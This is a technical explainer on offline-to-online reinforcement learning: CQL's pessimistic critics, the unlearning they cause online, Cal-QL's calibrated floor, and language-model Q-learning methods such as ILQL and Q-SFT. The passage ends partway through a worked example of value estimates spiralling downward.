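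Scores range from 0 for a random policy to 100 for the best result that any candidate could have reached with the full budget. The proposed method averaged 82.3. Spending the whole budget on one randomly chosen policy gave 64.3, and dividing it equally among all 16 gave 63.1. The best offline policy without further training scored 28.6. The comparison omits the obvious alternative of spending the whole budget on the policy with the best initial score.

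The method did worst on Swimmer and Ant, two simulated robots whose policies often showed no progress for a long time before they improved, so it could use up the budget looking for a sign of progress. Short trials of language model checkpoints have the same weakness because, as Kang and colleagues point out, the checkpoint that improves fastest at first may not finish highest. Trials are still useful for eliminating checkpoints that produce no mixed groups or lose held-out skills. For the rest, Bozkurt and colleagues give a reason to keep more than one candidate until the forecasts clearly differ.

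## How pessimistic value estimates cause unlearning

A critic can harm a good offline policy by overestimating the value of an unfamiliar option, as in Wang and colleagues' example of a robot that drifts towards a state outside its dataset. It can also do so by underestimating good, familiar actions, because mediocre actions then look better as soon as the robot tries them. These underestimates are a side effect of the pessimism that offline methods use to prevent overestimates.

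### Why offline training needs pessimism

During offline training, the policy shifts towards whichever actions the critic scores highest, and those are often actions whose values it overestimates. *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that this causes overestimation even if the critic's errors average zero. Suppose ten actions are each worth 0.5, and the critic's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate averages about 0.65, or about 0.82 with a thousand actions. Errors also tend to be largest for actions the dataset barely contains, so those actions often score highest, and bootstrapping passes their inflated values back to earlier steps.

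In the online stage, the robot would try the overrated action, get a poor result and lower the estimate, but it can't do this while learning from a fixed dataset. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem *extrapolation error* and demonstrated it on the simulated Hopper robot. In one experiment, two learners trained with the same algorithm on the same data, but only one chose the actions that produced the data. The other did much worse in every trial. In a second experiment, the learner trained on a million steps recorded from a trained expert. It soon switched to actions the expert would not have taken, and its value estimates diverged.

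The problem persists even when there are few possible actions. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested existing methods on Atari games, where the player has only a handful of actions to choose from, and the methods performed worse than the policy that had produced their data. So a language model's finite vocabulary would not by itself prevent the problem in a critic trained on stored text.

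### The CQL objective

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), introduced by Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, adds a penalty to the critic's training. In its basic form, the critic minimises

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-r-\gamma\,\bar Q(s',a')\big)^2\Big],$$

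where D is the dataset, π is the current policy, a′ is the action π would choose in s′, and Q̄ is a slowly updated copy of the critic.

The first average lowers the values of actions the policy would choose in recorded states. The average after the minus sign raises the values of actions in the data. If the policy chooses each action as often as it appears in the data, the two averages cancel. The squared term is the ordinary bootstrapping error, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

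For a critic that stores a separate number for every state and action, each round of training has an exact solution:

$$Q(s,a)=\text{target}-\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a\mid s)}-1\right).$$

Here π_β is the behaviour policy. Suppose the data contains a firm grip 80% of the time and a light grip 20%, while the new policy uses each half the time. With α = 0.1, the penalty raises the firm grip's estimated value by about 0.04 and lowers the light grip's by 0.15, so the policy's average estimated value falls by about 0.06. Kumar and colleagues proved that, with a large enough α, this average does not exceed the true value, although the estimate for a single action still can.

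Two features of the objective can push estimates much too low. If an action never appears in the data, π_β is zero and the formula sets no lower limit on the action's estimated value. In a neural network, only the parameters shared between actions limit how far the estimate falls. The penalty's reductions also accumulate through bootstrapping. In a 40-step task with a reward of 1 for success, a penalty that lowers the policy's value by 0.02 at every step can make the estimate at the first step about 0.8 too low, which is most of the task's value.

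The penalty helps in offline training. On recordings of an expert HalfCheetah, soft actor-critic without the penalty scored −1.9 and CQL scored 104.8, on a scale where an expert scores 100. Imitation did as well, at 107.0, but on a mixture of random and expert recordings it scored only 1.3, while CQL scored 92.5.

### How low estimates backfire online

Suppose a robot in one state can take action A, which is common in its data, or action B or C, which are not. CQL's value estimates rank the three actions correctly but are all far too low.

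| Action | True return | Estimate after offline training | After one trial of B | After many trials of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.06 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

1. The online stage begins. The policy prefers A, which has the highest estimate, and earns 0.8.
2. While exploring, the robot tries B and gets a return of 0.3. The critic moves its estimate 60% of the way from −0.3 to 0.3, which gives 0.06.
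3. B now has a higher estimate than A, so the policy switches to B and loses 0.5 per attempt.
4. Further trials raise B's estimate to 0.3. The robot seldom tries A any more, so nothing corrects its estimate of 0.05. Even C could overtake A, since its true return is 0.1.
5. Performance recovers once the robot returns to A often enough to learn its real value. Old recordings in the replay buffer can help, because without them the critic trains only on what the worsened policy does.

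The critic's new estimate for B is accurate. The harm comes from correcting it before A's. If the robot had tried A first, the same kind of update would have raised A's estimate to 0.5, higher than the other two estimates could rise. With only three actions, this would usually happen, because the offline policy mostly chooses A. But a robot arm has countless possible actions in every state, and updates to a shared network correct their estimates unevenly, so some poor action's estimate is likely to rise above those of better actions.

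An offline estimate for A above 0.3 would also have prevented the switch, which is the idea behind the Cal-QL method.

### The pick-and-place experiment

Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (*Cal-QL*, 2023) looked for this failure in a simulated robot arm that works from camera images. The arm must pick up an object and put it in a container while ignoring a second object, and it earns a reward only for success. They used four methods to train policies offline for 50,000 training steps, then online for 100,000 steps of interaction.

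CQL, IQL, AWAC and TD3+BC all started the online stage at a success rate of about 50%. CQL's success rate dropped sharply, then recovered and rose to 97%. The other three, which keep the policy close to recorded behaviour, avoided such a collapse but improved slowly, with IQL reaching 81% and AWAC 73%. CQL still had lower regret (0.15) than IQL (0.32) or AWAC (0.38), where 1 is the worst possible. Of these three, CQL was the best choice for a developer who can tolerate some early failures.

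Nakamoto and colleagues then plotted CQL's average Q-value on the dataset. At the end of offline training, it was far below the true returns, and it jumped when the online stage began. Performance recovered during the same period that the Q-values rose to their true range.

This timing fits the three-action example but can't establish the cause. A recovering policy earns more reward, so an accurate critic's estimates would rise whatever had caused the drop in performance. Nakamoto and colleagues also cut α from 5 to 0.5 for the online stage of this task, and a weaker penalty raises Q-values by itself. An average over the dataset also can't show whether the critic came to rate a worse action above a better one in the same state. A more direct test would record the critic's estimates for both the offline policy's action and the action the robot now takes, in the states the robot visits.

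Other results in the same work support this explanation. CQL also dipped on kitchen and robot-hand tasks, where α stayed the same, so a dip doesn't require cutting α. In a maze task with varied recordings, CQL's Q-values needed little correction and its performance did not dip. When the recordings came from a script that always walked between the same two points, the Q-values started much too low. Performance fell as they rose, and CQL never recovered. The two sets of recordings also differed in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the Q-values. A competing explanation attributes the dip to how the policy changes rather than to the critic.

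Switching the penalty off when the online stage begins does not reliably prevent unlearning. Across 11 tasks, continuing with CQL online raised the average score from 42 to 71, while switching to soft actor-critic, which has no such penalty, lowered it to 29. The critic still needs something to limit overestimates while it has little online data. On the pick-and-place task, IQL also often unlearned when the researchers made its policy updates more aggressive. They attribute this to overestimated values for actions outside the data.

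Pretrained critics can also fail to help for reasons other than pessimism. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* compared pretrained critics with randomly initialised ones on six simulated manipulation tasks, starting from the same imitation-trained policy. The pretrained critics, which used ordinary bootstrapping, gave little or no lasting benefit and sometimes slowed learning. The proposed reason is that such a critic estimates the value of actions under the starting policy, whereas online training needs their value under a better one. Data from a single policy also varies so little that the critic barely learns to distinguish between actions. Filling the replay buffer with attempts by several policies, all trained on the same kind of data, improved results by 26% on average over ordinary critic pretraining.

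That experiment measured how much a critic helps and didn't test why CQL's performance dips, so it doesn't contradict Nakamoto and colleagues' explanation. But it suggests checking whether the offline critic is worth keeping before trying to repair it.

### Where language models have such a critic

GRPO and DPO don't train a critic, so they can't pass on a pessimistic one. PPO's value model does estimate V, but from the current model's own answers and with no penalty on unsupported tokens. If its estimate for a half-written answer is too low, every possible next token looks better than it should, but the error alone doesn't favor any token over the others.

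Offline Q-learning for text is much closer to the robot case. *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method, implicit language Q-learning (ILQL). ILQL starts with an SFT model trained on the stored text. A second network, also built on a pretrained language model, learns Q for each token and V for each partial text.

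The target for Q is r + γV(s′). V learns from the Q-values of recorded tokens, with a loss that penalises underestimates more heavily than overestimates. If half the recorded continuations are worth 0 and half are worth 1, an ordinary average is 0.5, but a loss that weights underestimates nine times as heavily gives 0.9. V therefore approaches the value of the best recorded continuation without evaluating Q on unrecorded ones.

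To generate text, ILQL adjusts the SFT model's probabilities:

$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto \pi_\beta(a\mid s)\,e^{\beta\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))}.$$

Here the SFT model is used as π_β, and β controls how strongly the critic influences the choice of token. Suppose the SFT model gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, and their advantages are −0.5 and +0.5. With β = 2, the second token's probability rises from 40% to 83%.

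The SFT model gives even absurd tokens a small probability, and their Q-values could be anything. ILQL therefore adds a CQL penalty, which for tokens is the standard cross-entropy loss applied to the Q-values. *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* (2023) describes a variant that ties the Q-values to the SFT model's predictions instead of the recorded tokens.

In one test, a model based on GPT-2 small asked questions about a hidden image and lost points whenever the reply was "yes" or "no". ILQL scored −5.57, a token-level version of CQL −7.32 and SFT −10.85. ILQL's scores also varied much less with the training settings than CQL's.

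ILQL's pessimism should be less dangerous in online training than CQL's is for a robot. ILQL's penalty lowers the value estimates of tokens that are not in the dataset relative to those that are. V learns only from tokens in the dataset, so the low estimates do not directly reduce the value estimates of earlier steps. This prediction follows from the loss functions, but Snell and colleagues did not test it because they trained only offline.

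ILQL has to train new output layers for Q and V from scratch. *Q-SFT*, by Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024), avoids this by storing the values in a language model's existing token probabilities. It scales rewards so that no return exceeds 1 and trains two copies of the pretrained model. One copy learns by ordinary SFT. The other learns token probabilities p that serve as value estimates, and for a recorded token a its loss is

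$$-\,w\log p(a\mid s)-\sum_{a'\ne a}\frac{1-w}{|\mathcal A|-1}\log p(a'\mid s),\qquad w=r+\gamma\max_{a'}\frac{p(a'\mid s')}{\pi_\beta(a'\mid s')},$$

where |𝒜| is the size of the vocabulary. If w is 0.7, the model learns to give the recorded token a probability of 0.7 and to divide the other 0.3 among the remaining tokens. The final policy multiplies the ordinary SFT model's probability for each token by exp(βp).

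Hong and colleagues proved that, except for tokens with almost no value, the estimate p lies between π_β(a|s)Q\*(s,a) and Q\*(s,a), where Q\* is the value under the best possible policy. The estimates are therefore pessimistic, especially for rare tokens. If a token's Q\* is 0.8 and it appears 5% of the time in the data, its estimate could be as low as 0.04.

On a game of twenty questions, Q-SFT scored −13.1, better than ILQL (−14.2) and SFT (−17.3). On a simulated robot, it picked up objects 94% of the time, against 78% for CQL. All the training was offline, and Hong and colleagues left online use as an open question. A possible difficulty is that if the model trained on its own new answers instead of the dataset, a token it already wrote often could gain a higher value estimate just for being common, and the model would then write it even more often.

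### Attempts to use Q-learning online

Later online methods have mostly avoided inheriting a pessimistic critic. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, define the value of a token as

$$Q(s,a)=\tau\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_b(a\mid s)}+V(s),$$

where π_b is the SFT model and τ sets the strength of the KL penalty. The trained policy π starts as a copy of π_b, so the logarithm is zero and every token in a given state starts with the same value. V starts from random parameters. The method matched PPO's reward on summarisation and dialogue with a 1-billion-parameter model, and a language model acting as judge preferred its answers. It shows that token-level Q-learning can work online, but not what would happen with a critic from ILQL or Q-SFT.

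*DialogXpert* (2025) also trains a bootstrapped Q-network online, using a language model to help choose among a limited set of dialogue actions, but its loss doesn't penalize untried actions. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (Verma, Tec and colleagues, 2026) uses ILQL itself but remains offline because of the cost of online interaction. *QLASS* (2025) adds that random exploration almost never produces useful text, which is another reason to start from stored data. Moving from a pessimistic offline critic to online training with the same critic, the step that caused trouble for CQL, therefore remains largely untested in language models.

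### When a language model could unlearn this way

Four conditions would have to hold together:

- **The online stage keeps the offline Q-critic.** The usual sequence of SFT, DPO and GRPO doesn't meet this condition.
- **The critic rates good answers below what worse answers really earn.** Narrow data makes this more likely. So do long answers if the critic bootstraps through tokens the policy chooses, as CQL does. An error of only 0.0001 per token adds up to 1 over 10,000 tokens.
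- **Online updates correct some answers before others.** This is hard to avoid when the model samples only a few of the possible continuations.
- **The policy follows the critic closely.** A policy tied to the SFT model changes more slowly, but it can still change.

The three-action example shows how much the last condition matters. Suppose an SFT model gives A, B and C probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%, and the policy uses ILQL's formula with β = 10. B's probability starts at about 0.3%. After the trial that raises B's estimate to 0.06, its probability rises only to 9%, whereas a policy that always took the highest-rated action would switch to B completely. B's probability is 52% once its estimate reaches 0.3. The SFT model's preference for A delays the shift to B, which gives the critic more time to correct its estimate of A.

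An agent that learns a Q-critic from old customer conversations and then keeps learning from live ones could meet all four conditions. Before the agent goes live, its developers can check the critic by comparing its estimates at the start of held-out conversations with how those conversations turned out. If 60% of them succeeded and the critic's average estimate is 5%, the critic's values are on the wrong scale for online training.

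## Calibrated Q-learning

In the earlier three-action example, CQL's estimate for the good action A was so low that a poor action looked better as soon as the robot tried it. Calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL), developed by Nakamoto and colleagues, changes one term of CQL to make this less likely. The penalty stops lowering an estimate once it is below the return that the behaviour policy earned.

### The definition of calibration

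Let μ be a *reference policy* and V^μ(s) the return it really earns from state s. A critic Q for the learned policy π is *calibrated* with respect to μ if, in every state of the dataset,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]\;\ge\;V^{\mu}(s).$$

"Calibrated" here means only that the value estimate is at least the reference policy's value, V^μ. This is weaker than the usual meaning in machine learning, that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. An estimate of 5 would satisfy it in a task where the maximum return is 1. CQL's pessimism is supposed to supply the upper limit by keeping the estimate below the learned policy's true value, V^π. If the learned policy is worse than the reference policy, no estimate can meet both conditions.

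In principle, any policy can serve as the reference. Nakamoto and colleagues use the behaviour policy because they can estimate its value directly from the recorded data, without bootstrapping.

### The one-line change

In CQL's penalty, Cal-QL replaces Q(s, a) with the larger of Q(s, a) and V^μ(s), but only in the part that pushes values down:

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\big[\max(Q(s,a),\,V^{\mu}(s))\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\text{bootstrapping error}.$$

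While an estimate is above the floor, training works exactly as in CQL. Below the floor, the maximum equals V^μ(s), which doesn't depend on the critic's parameters, so the penalty no longer lowers the estimate, and only the other two terms can raise it.

The floor for a recorded step is the discounted sum of the rewards that followed it in the same recording. If a reward of 1 came 20 steps later and γ is 0.99, the floor is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. If the recording ended in failure, the floor is 0.

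One recording gives a noisy estimate of V^μ. Suppose half the recordings that pass through similar states succeed, so V^μ is about 0.5, and the critic's estimate is 0.3. A floor at exactly V^μ would stop the push-down completely. When the floor is a single return of 1 or 0, the push-down stops only for steps from the successful recordings and continues at half strength overall. Nakamoto and colleagues checked whether such errors matter by training a network to predict the returns in a simulated kitchen and using its predictions as the floor. Performance hardly changed. But the network still learned from complete returns, so the experiment didn't test Cal-QL without them.

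The full procedure is:

1. For every recorded step, compute the return to the end of the episode and store it with the step.
2. Draw a batch of steps. In each recorded state, sample some actions from the current policy and some at random.
3. Update the critic with the objective above. In the published code, the floor protects the actions sampled from the policy but not the random ones.
4. Update the policy towards actions the critic rates highly, with soft actor-critic's usual bonus for staying random.
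5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the whole offline stage, which took 20,000 updates for a simulated robot hand and a million for the maze tasks.
6. Let the robot act, store its attempts with their returns, and continue with steps 2 to 4 on a mixture of old and new data.

The penalty and the floor both remain in use during the online stage. For new steps, the floor comes from the robot's own attempts, so it can rise as the robot improves.

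### What the floor prevents

In the same state, actions A, B and C have true returns of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, and the episode ends after any of them. If the operators chose A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each, the floor is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.5.

Under CQL, the estimate for A was 0.05, and B's estimate exceeded it after one trial. If the policy nearly always chooses A, calibration requires A's estimate to be about 0.5 or more. B's estimate then rises no higher than 0.3, however often the robot tries B, so the policy stays with A, and A's own results raise its estimate to 0.8.

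Calibration guards only against actions worse than the reference policy. Suppose another action, D, returns 0.6 and doesn't appear in the recordings. After a few trials its estimate approaches 0.6, which is higher than A's estimate of 0.5, so the policy switches from an action worth 0.8 to one worth 0.6. In this state, calibration limits the possible loss to 0.3 per attempt, the gap between A's true return and the floor. Under CQL, any action worth more than 0.05 could displace A.

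The guarantee has two other gaps. It applies to the average estimate over the policy's actions, so the estimate for one good action can still be too low. It also covers only states in the dataset, so it doesn't prevent the overestimates that Wang and colleagues described for unfamiliar states.

### The regret bound

Nakamoto and colleagues split the regret over K online rounds into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(K)=\underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\big[V^{\star}(s_0)-\max_a Q^k(s_0,a)\big]}_{\text{miscalibration}}+\underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a Q^k(s_0,a)-V^{\pi^k}(s_0)\big]}_{\text{overestimation}}.$$

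Here s₀ is the starting state, V* is the best achievable value, and Qᵏ and πᵏ are the critic and policy in round k. The critic's highest estimate appears in both parts with opposite signs, so it cancels and leaves the ordinary definition of regret. In the example, V* is 0.8, and one attempt gives:

| Situation | Highest estimate | Policy earns | Miscalibration | Overestimation | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
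| CQL, after the switch to B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Cal-QL, still choosing A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Cal-QL, after the switch to D | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| A critic that wrongly rates C at 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Pessimism keeps the overestimation part small, and the floor limits the miscalibration part. The informal version of the theorem combines them. With high probability,

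$$\mathrm{Reg}(K)=\tilde O\Big(\min\Big\{C^{\mu}H\sqrt{dK\log|\mathcal F|},\;\;K\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^{\star}(s_0)-V^{\mu}(s_0)\big]+H\sqrt{d_\mu K\log|\mathcal F|}\Big\}\Big).$$

H is the number of steps in an episode, 𝓕 is the set of value functions the critic can represent, and d and d_μ measure how complex the learning problem is. C^μ is larger when the dataset covers the best policy's behaviour poorly. Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors.

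Total regret is at most about the smaller of two amounts. The first grows with the square root of the number of rounds, K, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The second grows each round by at least the gap between the best policy and the reference policy, so over a long run it tightens the bound only when the people or programs in the recordings were already close to the best possible. In that case, the bound can be tighter than an earlier one for Hybrid RL, a method that mixes offline and online data with neither pessimism nor a floor.

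The theorem describes an idealised algorithm. Its critic is an exact least-squares fit rather than a neural network trained by gradient descent. The algorithm also raises every estimate that is below the floor, whereas the practical loss only stops pushing those estimates down. The proof assumes that every critic under consideration is already pessimistic, which is what CQL's penalty is meant to achieve. Finally, the idealised critic starts at zero everywhere rather than from an offline stage, so a bound on its total regret doesn't rule out a drop in the first online rounds, which is the problem Cal-QL addresses.

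### The 2023 results and the role of the data

The original experiments covered 11 simulated tasks: four mazes for a four-legged "ant" robot, three kitchen jobs, three robot-hand tasks and the pick-and-place task described earlier. The averages, with scores out of 100, were:

| Method | Score before online stage | Score after | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 | 0.22 |
| CQL | 42 | 71 | 0.41 |
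| IQL | 50 | 69 | 0.38 |

Cal-QL had the best final score on nine tasks, but its advantage over CQL varied widely by task. On a task where the hand turns a pen, CQL fell from 55 to 13 while Cal-QL rose from 79 to 99. This task accounts for about 40% of the difference between their final averages. In the two medium-sized mazes, the methods finished within a point of each other.

Nakamoto and colleagues attribute the unevenness to the data. The floor changes training only when it is above the critic's estimate, so they measured how often that happened. In a medium-sized maze with varied recordings, it almost never did, and Cal-QL behaved like CQL. Varied recordings include many of the actions a new policy might choose, so the penalty is less likely to push their values far down. They also tend to come from a poor behaviour policy, whose low returns set a low floor. In the maze with scripted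 recordings, where CQL never recovered from its drop, the floor was often above the estimate, and Cal-QL moved into the online stage without a drop.

Cal-QL doesn't always have this advantage on narrow data. On 15 datasets for simulated running, hopping and walking robots, CQL did slightly better. Its performance rose from 0.66 to 0.96, while Cal-QL's rose from 0.60 to 0.90, and its regret was 0.12, compared with 0.17 for Cal-QL. Three of the datasets contained only expert behaviour, and CQL had the lower regret on all three. These recordings don't end in a terminal state, so the researchers had to estimate the floor with a bootstrapped critic of the behaviour policy, which may have hurt Cal-QL's performance. *SMAC* (2026) avoids this issue by using plain CQL for datasets without complete returns.

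### Later tests

Other researchers have reproduced some of the advantage, but not all of it. Choi and Xu (2026), in *RankQ*, ran the released code and could not match the published scores for either method. They also changed some training settings on the door and ball tasks to keep learning stable. Their final success rates, next to the original ones, were:

| Task | CQL, 2023 | CQL, retest | Cal-QL, 2023 | Cal-QL, retest |
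|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, goal-directed data | 98% | 98% | 97% | 98% |
| Medium maze, mixed data | 98% | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Large maze, goal-directed data | 76% | 83% | 90% | 68% |
| Large maze, mixed data | 87% | 21% | 95% | 74% |
| Hand turns a pen | 13% | 82% | 99% | 99% |
| Hand opens a door | 88% | 92% | 92% | 93% |
| Hand moves a ball | 69% | 63% | 98% | 94% |

Cal-QL's average lead over CQL on these seven tasks shrank from 20 points to 12. CQL's collapse on the pen task did not recur, and results on the large mazes varied a lot between the three runs. Some simpler baselines also did much better than in 2023. For example, Hybrid RL reached 97% in the medium maze with mixed data, compared with near zero in the original experiments. Cal-QL still looks better than CQL on average, but the size of the 2023 gain depended partly on particular runs and settings.

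On harder problems, there may be no good policy for the floor to protect. *Flow Q-Learning* (2025) tests Cal-QL on five tasks from OGBench, a newer benchmark whose recordings show robots pursuing random goals. Cal-QL's success rate started at or near zero on all five and stayed at zero on four. Another method went from zero to 100% on one of those four, so that task could be learned online.

Cal-QL's performance can also fall during the online stage when the offline data comes from the robot's own experience. Su, Luo and Zhang (2025), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL*, trained robots from scratch with soft actor-critic and used the robots' experience as the offline dataset. On a scale where soft actor-critic given the whole budget scores 100, Cal-QL's score on a kitchen task fell during the online stage from 115 to 41 with one way of collecting data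 and from 142 to 25 with another.

Su and colleagues gave the robot 1 point when it finished a subtask, whereas the 2023 set-up gave points at every step for all the subtasks finished so far. When they switched to the 2023 reward, the first score fell less, from 87 to 50, and the second rose slightly, from 52 to 57, instead of falling. The switch also lowered the starting scores, which left less room for a fall, but the result still suggests that the timing of rewards matters. With a one-off reward, the recorded return, and therefore the floor, drops to zero after the last finished subtask.

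Dataset size mattered for the offline stage. On the one-legged Hopper, Cal-QL scored 28 after training on 200,000 steps from a good policy and 73 after training on a million.

#### Demonstrations without failures

Many robot datasets contain only successful demonstrations, which suit imitation but give Cal-QL little to learn from. *Policy Decorator* (Yuan, Mu and colleagues, 2024) used such data to improve imitation-trained policies on eight simulated tasks. Cal-QL helped on a few of the robot-hand tasks but failed completely on the four from ManiSkill, a benchmark that includes stacking cubes and inserting pegs. The researchers found that a critic trained only on successes did not help the online stage. The length of the tasks probably also contributed, since fine-tuning started to work when the researchers shortened them.

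Cal-QL's formula suggests why training on successes alone is a problem. If every recording earns 1 and there is no discounting, the floor is 1 in every recorded state. The penalty then can't push the estimated value of any action sampled from the policy below the highest possible return, which removes much of CQL's protection against overestimates. The critic also gets no examples of recorded actions that led to failure.

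*When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (2026) reports a similar result on a real robot. A policy trained by imitation inserted a peg in 70% of attempts. Cal-QL, trained offline on the same successful demonstrations, did much worse, and one version made jerky movements that caused four safety violations.

A dataset of mostly failures isn't enough by itself either. Choi and Xu collected 200 attempts by a vision-language-action model on each of three tasks, and about 80% of the attempts at the two harder tasks failed. Cal-QL's offline stage lowered the model's success at stacking cubes from 24% to 9%, and 800 online attempts brought it back to only 30%. Choi and Xu blame Cal-QL's penalty, which favours recorded actions over new ones even when the recorded actions led to failure. Their own method, RankQ, trains the critic to rank successful actions above altered versions of them, and it reached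 94%.

With 800 recorded attempts and many more online ones, Cal-QL did far better. Its cube-stacking policy raised the success rate on a real robot from 43% to 85%. The better of two RankQ versions reached 89%, which is only three more successes than Cal-QL in 72 attempts per policy.

Even when Cal-QL avoids a drop in performance, it can improve slowly. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports significantly slower improvement with Cal-QL than with its own method, which removes the pessimism online. *ANCHOR* (2026), which proposes a KL penalty for the online stage, likewise found that CQL's pessimism can limit final performance. The floor stops the penalty from pushing value estimates too low, but above the floor the penalty still favours old actions over new ones.

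### What Cal-QL would need in a language model

No test of Cal-QL on text seems to have been published. The closest work uses other forms of Q-learning, such as ILQL and the token-level CQL described earlier. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors* (2024) also uses CQL as its offline Q-learner. Cal-DPO has a similar name but is a preference-tuning method with no Q-critic. According to *QLASS*, Q-learning is difficult for language agents because the number of possible replies is unbounded and rewards are sparse. Cal-QL's floor on value estimates does not solve either problem.

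Cal-QL needs a pessimistic, bootstrapped Q-critic that stays in use online, and the usual sequence of SFT, DPO and GRPO has none. Cal-QL is more likely to suit token-level CQL than ILQL, whose value estimates may seldom be low enough for Cal-QL's lower bound on them to matter.

The fixed data would also need returns, and most post-training data lacks useful ones. SFT examples are nearly all good answers, so they have the same problem as demonstrations without failures. A preference pair shows which answer is better but not how much reward either would earn. Better sources would be logged agent runs with known outcomes, or a model's correct and incorrect answers to mathematics problems. The returns must measure the same reward that the online stage uses. If the online reward subtracts a KL or length penalty that the recorded returns leave out, the floor will be too high.

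Text has one practical advantage over robotics, which is that a developer can stop an answer at any point, have the behaviour policy write 16 continuations and count how many are correct. If four are, the estimate of V^μ at that point is 0.25, with a standard error of about 0.11. With a robot, someone would have to put every object back in place 16 times. Doing this at every token of a 10,000-token answer would take 160,000 continuations, so in practice a network would have to learn the floor from a sample of positions, much as in the kitchen experiment.

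Even an accurate floor would offer limited protection. If the logged answers are correct 25% of the time and offline training has raised the model's accuracy to 60%, the model could still switch to a kind of answer that is correct only 30% of the time.

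## Keeping or discarding the offline data

Cal-QL keeps the offline data in its training batches throughout the online stage. A developer could instead discard the data once offline training ends, as most language model recipes do with their SFT examples. Keeping it helps the network retain what it learned about situations the robot no longer visits, and supplies examples of success while the robot rarely succeeds on its own. But repeated training on a large dataset takes a lot of computation, and the behaviour in it may be worse than what the robot can already do.

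There are two common ways to keep the offline data. The first is to load it into the replay buffer and add new steps to the same buffer. With a million recorded steps, only about 5% of each batch is new after 50,000 online steps. The second is to keep offline and online data in separate buffers and draw a fixed share of each batch from each buffer, so that half of every batch can be new from the start.

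### RLPD: old data without offline training

*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023) introduced reinforcement learning with prior data (RLPD), which skips the offline training stage. The network starts from random weights and uses the offline data only during online training. *SERL* (2024), a software suite for training real robots, uses RLPD as its core algorithm and lists three changes that RLPD makes to methods such as soft actor-critic. RLPD draws half of each batch from the offline data and half from new data, updates the network several times for every step the robot takes, and adds layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the critic to a standard size.

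Ball and colleagues use layer normalisation because simply adding recordings to the buffer makes value estimates diverge, through the same extrapolation error that affects offline training. Layer normalisation keeps the signals inside the critic to a standard size, so the critic's output for an unfamiliar action can't grow without limit. Unlike CQL's penalty, it doesn't push down the estimates for new actions, so it doesn't discourage the robot from trying them.

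RLPD improved on earlier methods by up to 2.5 times. Ball and colleagues compared batches made of half offline data and half new experience with batches drawn from a single buffer holding both. When a simulated hand learned to open a door from human demonstrations, both versions explored equally well, but the half-and-half batches made training more stable. With a large amount of mediocre running and walking data, the single buffer helped at first but later hindered learning, probably because its batches contained too little new experience.

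### Removing the old data from pretrained robots

If a randomly initialized network with access to the recordings can beat a network already trained on them, as RLPD's success suggests, the offline stage of reinforcement learning may be contributing little. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (Zhou, Peng et al., 2024; ICLR 2025) tested the opposite approach, keeping the pretrained policy and critic but removing the recordings.

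On a simulated kitchen task, CQL, IQL and Cal-QL all improved when the training batches still included offline data. Without that data, CQL and IQL fell to almost a 0% success rate at the start of the online stage and never recovered. Cal-QL also fell, but it returned to roughly its starting level and then had difficulty improving further. In the terms used earlier, all three unlearned, and CQL and IQL also forgot.

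The team then varied the share of old data in Cal-QL's batches between 0% and 25%. With less old data, the critic's estimates on the old recordings drifted further and its bootstrapping error on them was larger. Its error on new data stayed small in every case, so a developer who logged only the training loss would have seen nothing wrong. A sample of old data is therefore worth keeping for measurement, even after old data is removed from training.

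### The downward spiral

Zhou and colleagues also found that value estimates on the new data fell at the start of the online stage, which they call a downward spiral. A small example shows how this can happen.

Suppose a robot moves from state s₁ to s₂ and then to s₃, and its old policy goes on to succeed 80% of the time. With no discounting, the true value of all three states is 0.8. The critic has learned this value for s₁ and s₂, which the recordings cover. But s₃ differs slightly from the recorded states, and pessimistic training has left its estimate at 0.2. Each update moves an estimate halfway to its target.

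1. The robot makes its first attempts. The target for the step from s₂ to s₃ is 0.2, so the estimate at s₂ falls from 0.8 to 0.5.
2. The target for the step from s₁ to s₂ is now 0.5, and the estimate at s₁ falls to 0.65.
3. Another round of updates lowers s₂ to 0.35 and s₁ to 0.5.
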